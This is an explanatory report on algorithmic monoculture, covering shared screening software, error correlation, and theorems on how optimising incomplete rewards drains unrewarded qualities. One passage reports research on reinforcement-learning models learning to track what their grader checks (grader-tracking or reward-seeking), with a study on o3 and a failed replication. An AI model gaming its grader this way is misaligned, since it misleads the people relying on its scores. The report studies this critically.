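# Algorithmic monoculture and the neglect of qualities that no customer rewards

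## Background on shared models and shared failures

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely similar ones. Suppose three employers use the same software to screen job applications, and it marks down every CV with a gap of more than a year. A woman who spent two years nursing a parent applies to all three, and all three reject her. If each employer had used different software, one program might have marked down career gaps, another foreign degrees, and the third frequent job changes. The employers would still have rejected good applicants, but mostly different ones, and the woman would probably have had an interview with at least one of them.

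This case is imaginary, but the arrangement is not rare. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 figure of 700 companies relying on a single screening vendor, HireVue.

The imaginary software might also send rejection letters that give no usable reason. Applicants would like one, but no employer considers the letters when it renews the contract, so the vendor has no commercial motive to improve them. The omission doesn't stop anyone from being hired, but it makes the service slightly worse for every rejected applicant at every client. It may be so widespread because the employers share the same software, but separate vendors selling to the same employers might all have left the reasons out too.

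### Basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and many users adapt to their own purposes. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are examples. A deployment is one institution's use of a model, so three employers with the same screening software have three deployments, even if the software runs on a single foundation model.

A principal is a person or institution that a model works for and whose rewards or payments shape it. The employers are principals, but the applicants are not, even though the decisions affect them. An attribute is a quality of a system's output or effects that people care about, such as accuracy, security, variety or, here, the usefulness of a rejection letter. A performance measure is whatever a principal checks and pays for when judging a model, such as recruiters' hours saved or the share of new hires who stay a year.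 An attribute is unrewarded when no principal's performance measure counts it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to include systems built in similar ways. The wider sense fits present practice better, since few institutions run exactly the same program with the same settings. The opposite is polyculture, in which different decision-makers rely on different algorithms.

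### What institutions can share

Institutions can share the same system, components of a system, or the measure they use to judge systems. Each kind of sharing has different consequences and requires different remedies.

In the simplest case, every employer runs the same deterministic program with the same hiring criteria. Bommasani and colleagues point out that each applicant would then get an interview everywhere or nowhere. They add that real arrangements are looser, because a vendor may customise its product for each client and a client may combine the vendor's recommendation with other information.

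Component sharing, which means building separate systems from common parts such as training data or a base model, is hard to see from outside. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) compiles a public record of dealings between AI organisations, which lists the data-labelling company Scale AI as a supplier to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A customer who moved from one of those four to another for an independent second opinion might therefore get a model whose training data was partly handled by the same company, though the record does not show that all four received the same data. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a testable "component-sharing hypothesis" that if deployed systems share components, more people will get bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

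Buyers can judge systems by the same measure without using the same software. If ten vendors trained ten screening models on separate data and sold them all to employers who look only at recruiters' hours saved, none of the vendors would have a reason to spend money on rejection letters. All ten would neglect the letters even though their systems had nothing in common, and breaking up a dominant supplier to create variety would not improve them. Anyone who blames monoculture for the neglect of some attribute first has to rule out a shared measure as the cause.

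### How few suppliers there are

The figures for 2026 do not agree well, mainly because they count different things. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all suppliers. The index is 10,000 under monopoly and approaches zero when many small suppliers share the market.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the prices suppliers charge for running language models, reports a concentration index of 2,086 for the first quarter of 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier. Over the same period, the combined share of the four largest suppliers fell from about 95% to 81%. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reports a much lower index, near 1,150, with the largest supplier at 19% of use and every other supplier below 16%. That estimate is based on one platform,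 OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Its users presumably like to switch models, so the platform probably shows more variety than ordinary hospitals or councils would. Even on OpenRouter, a small number of commercial suppliers dominated translation, programming, legal and health-related tasks during 2025, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic has 32% of use among business customers, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, for a total of 77%. The estimate deserves less weight because it comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

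Other researchers have counted business relationships instead of usage. Cen and colleagues ran searches around 36 large model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents, and used a language model to extract which companies deal with each other. Among the 1,204 companies with model-related ties, the most connected tenth held 84.6% of those ties. This is limited evidence of concentration, because that tenth includes about 120 companies, ties don't measure sales, and searches that start from large providers will find those providers well connected. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, examined the annual reports that UK listed companies published in 2025 and found Microsoft named as an AI vendor in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Only 19.2% of the reports mentioned a vendor, so these counts are better evidence of the suppliers' ranking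 than of their shares.

Companies that name different vendors may still be running the same model. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models in its own products. Two customers of the same vendor may also use different models, since each large supplier sells several.

Cloud computing, the rented hardware on which most models run, is by most counts a more concentrated market than the models. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the three largest cloud firms at 63% of the market, and among UK financial firms the top three accounted for 79% of cloud and compute relationships in the official survey that DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises. But sharing a data centre mostly produces shared outages and does not make two models misjudge the same applicant. The model figures are more relevant to shared misjudgement and neglect, and the fairest reading of them is that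 a handful of suppliers serve most of the demand, though their hold has loosened since 2023.

### Error correlation with two deployments

How much it matters that two institutions use similar systems depends on error correlation, which is how much more often the systems are wrong on the same cases than their error rates alone would predict.

Take two deployments that judge the same cases. The first errs at rate p1 and the second at rate p2. Let E1 equal 1 on each case where the first deployment errs and 0 elsewhere, and define E2 likewise for the second. The product E1·E2 equals 1 only where both err, so its average is the joint failure rate. By definition, the covariance of E1 and E2 is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, that is, the joint failure rate minus p1·p2. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard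 deviation of a quantity that takes only the values 0 and 1 is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

joint failure rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)).

The rate at which two systems are both wrong is the overlap expected if their errors were independent, plus the extra overlap due to correlation. Researchers use the first term as the baseline for measuring excess agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, p1 and p2, and it cannot fall below p1 + p2 − 1 or below zero.

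In the worked example, two systems have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of cases. If the less accurate system repeats every error of the more accurate one, both fail on 5%. The joint failure rate is therefore ten times higher in the second situation, although each system's accuracy is unchanged.

Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same two employers. One employer wrongly rejects 100 of them and the other wrongly rejects 50.

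| Relation between the errors | Correlation ρ | Rejected by both | Rejected by exactly one | Rejected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 5 | 140 | 145 |
| Moderate overlap | 0.3 | about 25 | about 100 | about 125 |
| Complete overlap | about 0.69 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Because two systems with different error rates cannot err on exactly the same cases, complete overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 rather than 1. A reported correlation of 0.3 may therefore look mild even though it is more than 40% of the maximum.

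Every row has 150 wrongful rejections, so correlation by itself does not add errors. It concentrates them, so that fewer applicants are wrongly rejected but more are wrongly rejected twice. The bottom row is worse than the top row only if a double rejection harms a person more than twice as much as a single one. This assumption is plausible for jobs, since one interview may be all an applicant needs, but it will not hold everywhere.

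The gap widens quickly with more decision-makers. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently of one another, the chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten run the same program, the chance is one in ten.

Bommasani and colleagues define a systemic failure as one person getting a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure outcome homogenization, the tendency of the same people to get bad results everywhere, by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate the null model predicts. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The values in the table are 1, about 5, and 10. Dividing by the predicted rate keeps inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous merely because they fail often, and it reveals when very accurate systems keep failing the same few people.

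### Chance failure and steady neglect

All of this arithmetic concerns what may be called chance failure, in which a system works on most cases and goes wrong on some. The chance lies in which people happen to fall into the system's blind spot. The woman with the career gap was not rejected at random, because the software would reject her again tomorrow.

Steady neglect, by contrast, occurs when a system delivers less of an attribute than people want in practically every case. The rejection letters are an example. No single letter has gone wrong, and the shortfall in each may be small, but every applicant is affected.

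The formula shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose one deployment sends a letter without a usable reason in 98% of rejections and another does so in 97%. The overlap is then at least 98% + 97% − 100%, or 95%, and at most 97%. Between 95% and 97% of applicants rejected by both therefore get two useless letters, whether or not the systems share parts. Correlation between errors, which could change the joint failure rate tenfold in the earlier example, can change it by at most two percentage points here.

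We can learn very little about steady neglect from error correlation, however carefully it is measured. To tell whether sharing a model caused the neglect, we need to know whether the deployments would have neglected the attribute just as much if different developers had built them. If some independent vendors' systems would have written decent letters, sharing has spread an omission that would otherwise have stayed local. If none would have, because no employer rewards good letters, sharing is not the cause.

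Steady neglect is also harder to notice than a wrongful rejection, which can come to light when another employer hires the same person and she does well. If every system leaves the same thing out of its rejection letters, people have no better letters to compare them with and may come to think the omission is normal.

Both conditions can occur in one system. A programming assistant that regularly leaves out a security check causes no visible harm until an attacker discovers the pattern and breaks into many of the resulting programs in the same week.

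### The crop analogy

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of genetically similar plants. In 1970 most hybrid corn in the United States carried the same inherited trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which spared seed producers from removing tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, and the country lost roughly 15% of its crop.

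The corn blight episode resembles component sharing more than the use of one identical product, since many different hybrids from competing seed firms had the trait in common. Buyers and sellers favoured a property that saved money over one that nobody was paying for, resistance to a disease not yet present. The episode does not prove that AI models from one supplier, or from several, share a weakness; only measurement can settle that. Nor does it prove that variety is better on balance, because the shared trait lowered costs in the years before the fungus arrived, and a full account would weigh those savings against the loss. It is also no precedent for an attribute that is a little worse everywhere and that no buyer checks, because the blight was a sudden shock that farmers could see in their fields, and seed firms went back to other cytoplasm within a few seasons. Kleinberg and Raghavan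 argue that algorithmic monoculture can do harm without any shock, but the harm they have in mind is a lower quality of decisions, which employers do care about.

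## The argument that one omission spreads through a shared model

The argument that a shared model causes steady neglect starts from the fact that every performance measure leaves out some of what people care about. Training a model heavily on the measure draws effort away from whatever it omits. If each institution had its own model, the omissions would differ, and a quality missing in one place could survive in another. When they all use the same model, every deployment has the same omission, and nobody has a better version to copy.

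The first two steps have mathematical support. The third is weaker, because it takes for granted that separate models would have had different omissions.

### How optimisation drains what a measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who gives an AI system a task and an incomplete description of what she wants. The world in their model has L attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them. Resources are finite, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system's reward depends on only J of the L attributes. The system changes the world little by little, always within the resource constraint, until its reward is as high as possible.

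By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose one missing attribute were still above its floor. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources on an attribute that the reward counts. The reward would then rise, so the state would not be final. The missing attribute falls only because it uses resources that could raise the reward, and the proof does not require the system to be hostile to it.

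Their example is a system that ranks posts for a social network. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path from illustrative starting values.

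| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Rewarded score | Full utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | about 7.07 | 0 | about 14.14 | about 14.14 |

Optimisation helps the designers at first but eventually leaves them worse off than when they started. The last stretch is the most wasteful because it raises the rewarded score by about 1% and eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the reward, and each ended in a loss for the designers.

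Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which such losses have no limit. First, for any chosen level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a sufficiently low minimum value. If both conditions hold, fully optimising any incomplete reward brings utility down to the chosen level or below. If the compactness condition fails, a system can maximise some incomplete reward while repeatedly returning to acceptable states.

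The proof extends the earlier one. It starts from the state with the highest reward among the acceptable states, which are those at least as good as the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that this state exists. If a missing attribute can still fall there, lowering it allows the reward to rise further. The new state has a higher reward than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable, and a system that keeps raising its reward will end up in states like it.

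Losses in the ranking example are limited because the constraint squares each value. A negative value for diversity would use up resources just as a positive one does, so the system gains nothing by going below zero. Many real attributes probably behave this way. A rejection letter, for example, can be useless but hardly infinitely bad. For these attributes, the model supports a prediction of complete neglect, but not the talk of catastrophe that often accompanies such theorems.

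Designers cannot simply write a complete reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards with commercial contracts, which leave things out because the drafters did not foresee them, could not afford to spell them out or had no way to verify them. The paper calls the same failing in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

A developer can revise a reward, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps improving for a while if people regularly change the reward to count whatever they currently care about most, provided that the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to react. They also prove that no loss occurs if the system holds every missing attribute constant, but they concede that this is hard when the list of missing attributes is long and partly unknown. Revision depends on somebody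 who watches the missing attributes and has the power to change the reward, and customers are unlikely to watch an attribute they do not reward.

### Effort moves to the work that pays

Economists found the same problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

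In their model an agent divides effort between tasks that may compete for it. Suppose the principal can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all. The best reward for each unit of effort on the first task is then

reward = B1 − B2·(C12/C22).

B1 and B2 are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. C12 and C22 describe how the agent's costs rise with effort, and the ratio C12/C22 is how much effort on the second task is displaced by one more unit on the first. Suppose an extra hour of either kind of teaching is worth $10, and each extra hour on tested skills displaces 0.6 hours of the rest. The best reward for teaching tested skills is then $4 an hour, which is the $10 gained minus the $6 of other teaching lost. A reward of $10 an hour would lead to too much test preparation.

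The displacement can also be negative, because some tasks make others easier. The best reward is then above $10, and the unmeasured task benefits from pay meant for the measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint excludes this case, since every attribute in their model uses up resources, so their theorems do not cover qualities that improve as a by-product of accuracy. The clarity of a programming assistant's explanations might be such a quality, if the training that improves its code also improves its explanations.

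At the other extreme, effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other. Any reward for the measured task then reduces effort on the unmeasured one to zero, and it may be best to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can check the completion date but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus would lead the builder to work faster and put less effort into both.

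A fixed wage gets some work done in this model because the agent is willing to do a certain amount without extra pay. Software may lack that willingness. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room and ignores a vase in its path. A human porter on the same terms would walk round the vase, because law, custom and the fear of blame fill the gaps in the porter's contract. A language model differs somewhat from the robot because it learns from human writing before any reward applies, and some habits in that writing may survive later training.

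The comparison suggests that automation could cause the neglect even if employers shared no software. A recruiter who writes her own rejection letters may add a sentence of explanation out of decency. If ten employers replace such recruiters with ten different programs, all ten programs may leave that sentence out. Anyone who compares today's shared software with the human recruiters of the past will therefore measure the combined effect of automation and sharing.

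Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. They concluded that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should get the rest, so that strong rewards for the first set do not draw effort from the second. Applied to AI, this favours separating systems by task, with one model ranking applicants and another writing to them. Separating systems by customer helps much less, because if ten employers each used their own model for both jobs, the letters would still compete with the ranking for effort in every model.

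### One agent with several paymasters

A shared model works for many principals at once. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gave the general theory of arrangements in which several principals independently try to influence one agent. One of its examples is a firm that answers to several levels of government. *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (Mastrolia and Ren, 2018) gives another example, in which the owners of neighbouring crops each pay the same beekeeper to place hives near their own plants.

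In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal offers the agent payments that depend on results, and the agent responds only to the total. Bernheim and Whinston prove that this total always brings about the agent's chosen action at the lowest possible cost, though the action may be a poor one. In a version where the agent chooses how hard to work, each of J principals weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against all of the extra cost. Under certain conditions, including that the agent dislikes risk, the agent works less hard than the principals would have chosen together. Mastrolia and Ren found a similar gap in a model where effort and results unfold continuously over time.

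This free-riding leaves the customers with less than they could have achieved by acting jointly. They would not necessarily have done better with separate agents, because a customer who valued an improvement enough to pay for it alone could still do so when others benefit too.

Bernheim and Whinston also describe a remedy in which the principals pay an intermediary who does not mind risk, and only the intermediary deals with the agent. The outcome is then the one that the principals would have chosen together. An AI developer has roughly this intermediary's position, since customers pay the developer and the developer sets the training reward. However, a flat subscription does not depend on results in the way the remedy requires. "Efficient" in this theory also means efficient for the principals, so job applicants who pay nothing do not enter the calculation, however well the intermediary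 does its work.

Neither Bernheim and Whinston's theory nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's combines several principals with rewards that omit attributes. The combination below is original to this report.

Let V1 be the reward that the first customer would set for a model of its own, V2 the second customer's, and so on up to Vn. Each depends only on the attributes which that customer's performance measure counts, and rises with each of them. Let w1 to wn be the weights that the developer gives the customers, perhaps according to what they spend. The developer trains the shared model on

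R = w1·V1 + w2·V2 + … + wn·Vn.

The combined reward R includes an attribute if at least one customer counts it. If no customer does, R omits it, and by Theorem 1 full optimisation leaves it at its floor in the shared model. Sharing a model makes no difference to this attribute, because it is also missing from V1, V2 and all the others, and the same theorem would put it at its floor in every model if each customer had a separate one.

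This is the main objection to the argument, and it follows from the same theorem that seemed to support the argument. The ten unrelated vendors who all neglected rejection letters illustrate the objection. An argument against sharing a model has to rely on attributes that somebody rewards, or on training that stops short of full optimisation.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers of equal size buy screening software. Nine pay only for the hours it saves recruiters. The tenth, a city council that has to justify its decisions, pays only for useful rejection letters. Call the hours saved A and the usefulness of the letters D, and suppose that A² + D² = 100 in any system a vendor can build.

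With separate models, the nine employers get A = 10 and D = 0, and the council gets A = 0 and D = 10. A shared model maximises 9A + D. The best point on the curve has nine times as much A as D, which gives everyone A ≈ 9.94 and D ≈ 1.10.

The average value of D rises only slightly, from 1 to 1.10, and that of A rises from 9 to 9.94. Both rise because a mixture of A and D on this curve gives a higher total than either extreme. The nine employers lose less than 1% of what they pay for and may never notice the change. The council loses 89% of what it pays for, and applicants no longer get excellent letters anywhere. If the council had not been paying for letters either, D would have been 0 with either separate models or a shared one.

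Whether applicants as a whole are worse off depends on how much a letter's benefit changes with its quality. If a letter with D = 1 does a tenth as much good as a letter with D = 10, the shared model is slightly better, since ten groups of applicants each get a little. If a letter is useless below D = 5, the shared model helps nobody, while separate models still help one group. Attributes that have no value below a threshold are therefore most at risk from a shared model. An explanation too vague to act on, for example, may be no more useful than no explanation.

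The near-constant average also depends on the shape of the trade-off. If the trade-off is a straight line, A + D = 10, each added unit of D takes away one unit of A. The shared model then puts all 10 units into whichever of A and D has more weight.

| Employers paying for letters | Average D, separate models | Highest D, separate models | D everywhere, shared model, curved trade-off | D everywhere, shared model, straight trade-off |
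|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 2 | 10 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 4 of 10 | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |

In the last row, a shared model either raises average letter quality by more than a third or reduces it to zero, depending only on the shape of the trade-off. Nobody can tell from theory alone which shape is closer to the truth for a given attribute. The example also assumes that every customer gets identical output, so the result would not apply to a vendor that could give the council its own version at little cost.

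When one employer in ten pays for letters, the combined reward includes D but gives it little weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of this kind, which rise with every attribute that people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. The paper responds to Neth's (2026) criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only rewards with attributes missing. In one of its examples, a restaurant system is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong weights it will serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

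Their theorem concerns the frontier, the set of outcomes at which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible outcomes are bounded, a badly weighted reward can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst point on that frontier, but no worse. In the ten-employer example, the frontier includes the point where A = 10 and D = 0, so a reward that includes letters can still nearly eliminate them. Cross and colleagues prove only that such rewards exist and leave open how often real training produces one.

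Small errors in the weights need not be disastrous. If people value 2A + D and the system maximises A + 2D, they still get 80% of the best possible value on the quarter circle used above. The council loses so much because its preferences differ completely from those of the other nine.

### Accidents, comparisons and grader-tracking

Theorem 1 describes training that has gone as far as it can. Actual training stops earlier, when time or money runs out or a customer is satisfied, and some of the unrewarded quality remains. How much remains probably varies with each developer's data, taste and luck.

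Suppose each independently built model has a 10% chance of writing decent letters although nobody asked for them. If ten employers use separate models, the chance that at least one of them gets decent letters is about 65%. If they all share one model, there is a 10% chance that all ten get decent letters and a 90% chance that none do. The expected number of employers with decent letters is one either way, but separate models make it more likely that a good example exists somewhere.

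A good example can change what customers pay for. An employer that has never seen an informative rejection letter has little idea what one would cost or whether applicants would value it. If a rival's software happens to write such letters and the rival gets fewer complaints, the employer may require them in its next contract. If both companies use the same model and it doesn't write informative letters, the rival's software can't provide this example. This seems the most plausible way that sharing a model can worsen the neglect of a quality no customer rewards. But older software, human recruiters, practice in other countries and research prototypes can also show employers what is possible.

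Sharing may also affect how far training goes. A developer with ten customers' money can afford more optimisation than one with a single customer, and in the ranking example, gaining the last 1% of the rewarded score eliminated all the remaining diversity and well-being. If developers push shared models closer to the limit, those models will neglect unrewarded attributes more than small separate ones would, even with identical incentives. But larger budgets can also loosen the constraint, since a more capable model may be able to write decent letters without ranking applicants any less well. The theory does not establish which effect is larger.

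Research on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever outputs a grader scores highly, suggests another way sharing a model could matter. A widely shared model learns from many kinds of task with different graders. A habit of explaining decisions well may raise its score on only a few of these tasks, whereas a habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying exactly that could raise it on nearly all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, starts from the hypothesis that tracking the grader raises a model's score under almost any reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of training and taught them what their grader rewarded. Later versions followed the grader's criteria more.

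*Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test whether broad training strengthens grader-tracking at the expense of habits that only some graders reward.

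The evidence so far is thin. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result and did not find the effect. The test used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 run also had no safety training, so it may be a poor guide to the models customers use.

Even if broad training does produce grader-tracking, some variety could survive. A model that adapts to whatever the local grader checks would save hours for the nine employers and write good letters for the council, provided it could tell them apart. Qualities that nobody checks would fare worst, because the model would no longer have habits that supplied them by accident.

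### When pooled demand supplies the missing quality

A shared model can also include an attribute that every separate model would lack. In the ten-employer example, better letters used resources in every deployment, but some improvements have a fixed cost that the developer pays only once. Suppose that teaching a model to write useful letters costs $100,000 and that each of ten employers would pay up to $15,000 for the result. No employer would commission the work alone. A developer that serves all ten could charge each of them $10,000, cover the cost and leave each employer better off.

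The employers may still try to free-ride, each hoping that the others will pay. A developer can prevent this by including the improvement in the standard price, but it cannot create demand if no employer would pay anything. Even if ten employers would pay $8,000 each, the total would fall short of the cost. Pooling demand helps when many customers value an attribute slightly, which may be true of a good share of the qualities missing from present contracts.

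Customers can pool information as well as money. Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, studied principals who each deal separately with the same agent but share the results and set the payments jointly. They prove that two identical principals can gain up to about n times as much in total by cooperating as by acting alone, where n is the number of actions open to the agent. With enough identical principals, the group captures almost all the value that the agent's work can create, because the principals can infer far more about how the agent behaved from many results than from one, and can then steer the agent with small payments.

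Some attributes go unrewarded because no single customer can measure them. One employer may receive too few complaints about its letters to learn anything, but ten employers using the same software could compare their records and write a standard into the contract. This is easier when the employers want the same thing. Bhaskar and colleagues show that finding the best joint contract for principals with differing circumstances becomes computationally intractable as the number of principals grows. The gains in their model also go to the principals, who no longer need to pay the agent much. Applicants would therefore get better letters only if the employers chose to use some of their joint influence to demand them.

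## The case against everyone using the same algorithm

The best-known objections to algorithmic monoculture use hiring as their main example. Computer scientists have shown that employers who all adopt a better algorithm can end up with worse staff. Philosophers have argued that a shared algorithm can shut one person out of too many opportunities at once. Neither objection has much to do with neglected qualities such as useful rejection letters.

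### Two firms and a more accurate ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and each candidate is worth the same to both. Neither firm knows how good the candidates are. Each chooses between a ranking by its own recruiter and a ranking from an outside algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same list with the same errors, whereas the two recruiters err independently. The firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

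Suppose three candidates, Ann, Ben and Cal, are worth 2, 1 and 0, and rankings of them follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in research on rankings. The probability of each possible ranking is then proportional to q raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, so a lower q means greater accuracy. Let q be 0.5 for each recruiter and 0.46 for the algorithm.

The correct ranking has no pairs in the wrong order and so has weight 1. Two rankings have one such mistake (weight q), two have two (weight q²), and the fully reversed ranking has three (weight q³). Adding up the weights gives the chance that each candidate comes top:

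Ann: 1/(1 + q + q²), Ben: q/(1 + q + q²), Cal: q²/(1 + q + q²).

A recruiter therefore puts Ann first 57.1% of the time, Ben 28.6% and Cal 14.3%. The algorithm puts Ann first 59.8% of the time, Ben 27.5% and Cal 12.7%. The firm that hires first can expect a value of 1.429 with a recruiter and 1.472 with the algorithm.

The value of the second hire depends on whom the first firm hired. If both firms use recruiters and the first hired Ann, the second firm's recruiter ranks Ben above Cal two times in three, for an expected value of 0.667. If the first hired Ben, the recruiter ranks Ann above Cal 76.2% of the time, for 1.524. If the first hired Cal, the expected value is 1.667. Weighting these values by the chances of each first hire (57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3%) gives 1.054. Adding the first hire's expected value of 1.429 gives the two firms a total of 2.483.

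If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the list. With evenly spaced candidates, errors put Ann in second place exactly as often as Cal, so its hire's expected value is 1. The total is 1.472 + 1 = 2.472, less than before.

The firms would still choose this because of what happens when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter. A recruiter choosing after a rival's algorithm gets 1.029 on average, while the algorithm choosing after a rival's recruiter gets 1.082. Each firm is equally likely to hire first or second, so its expected value is the average for the two positions.

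| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 1.2415 | 1.2288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.2766 | 1.2358 |

In both columns the algorithm is the better choice, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.2358, but would have got 1.2415 if both had kept their recruiters.

When both firms switch to the algorithm, the first hire improves by 0.043 because the list is more accurate, but the second worsens by 0.054 because the second firm no longer assesses the candidates independently. If the first firm has wrongly hired Ben, Ann is still available. A new recruiter would rank her above Cal 76% of the time, but the list that wrongly put Ben above her does so only 68% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. Under the conditions of their model, the committee does better to hire its first choice and rank the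 remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the second name on its original list.

Most of the benefit of an independent ranking goes to the other firm. If both firms use the algorithm and one goes back to its recruiter, that firm loses 0.007 and its rival gains 0.041. The highest total in the example, 2.505, comes when exactly one firm uses the algorithm. The algorithm is an improvement, and the loss comes only when both firms use it.

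### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general theorem assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first name on either list is better, on average, than the second. It also assumes that a firm hiring second does better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them worse off in total.

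The proof starts with an algorithm no better than the recruiters and improves it until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. Either way, the firm does worse than if both firms used recruiters, because a rival with the algorithm leaves weaker candidates behind. A slight further improvement makes the algorithm the better choice for the firm, but the two firms' total is still lower than if both used recruiters.

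In the worked example, this happens only in a narrow range of accuracy. A recruiter puts Ann first 57.1% of the time. Both firms adopt the algorithm once it does so more than about 59.3% of the time (q below about 0.468). Once it does so more than about 60.5% of the time (q below about 0.45), the total exceeds the recruiters' total and both firms are better off. Between these two thresholds, the loss is at most about 0.8%.

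Other settings give losses of a similar size. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in a case with three candidates and normally distributed errors. In an example with three firms and four candidates, the value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In Plackett-Luce, another common model of ranking, each place on the list is a fresh draw from the remaining candidates, so the second name is as good as an independent choice and firms lose nothing by sharing a ranking. With 15 candidates and a different error distribution, a firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

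In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a general limit on the loss. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon Kleinberg.) For any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, the firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement if no firm can gain by changing its ranking alone.

Their proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best arrangement. If earlier firms have already hired people who account for at least half of this group's value, the actual total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half is still available when each firm's turn comes, so the firms could get it by switching to the rankings they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their actual hires must already be worth at least that much.

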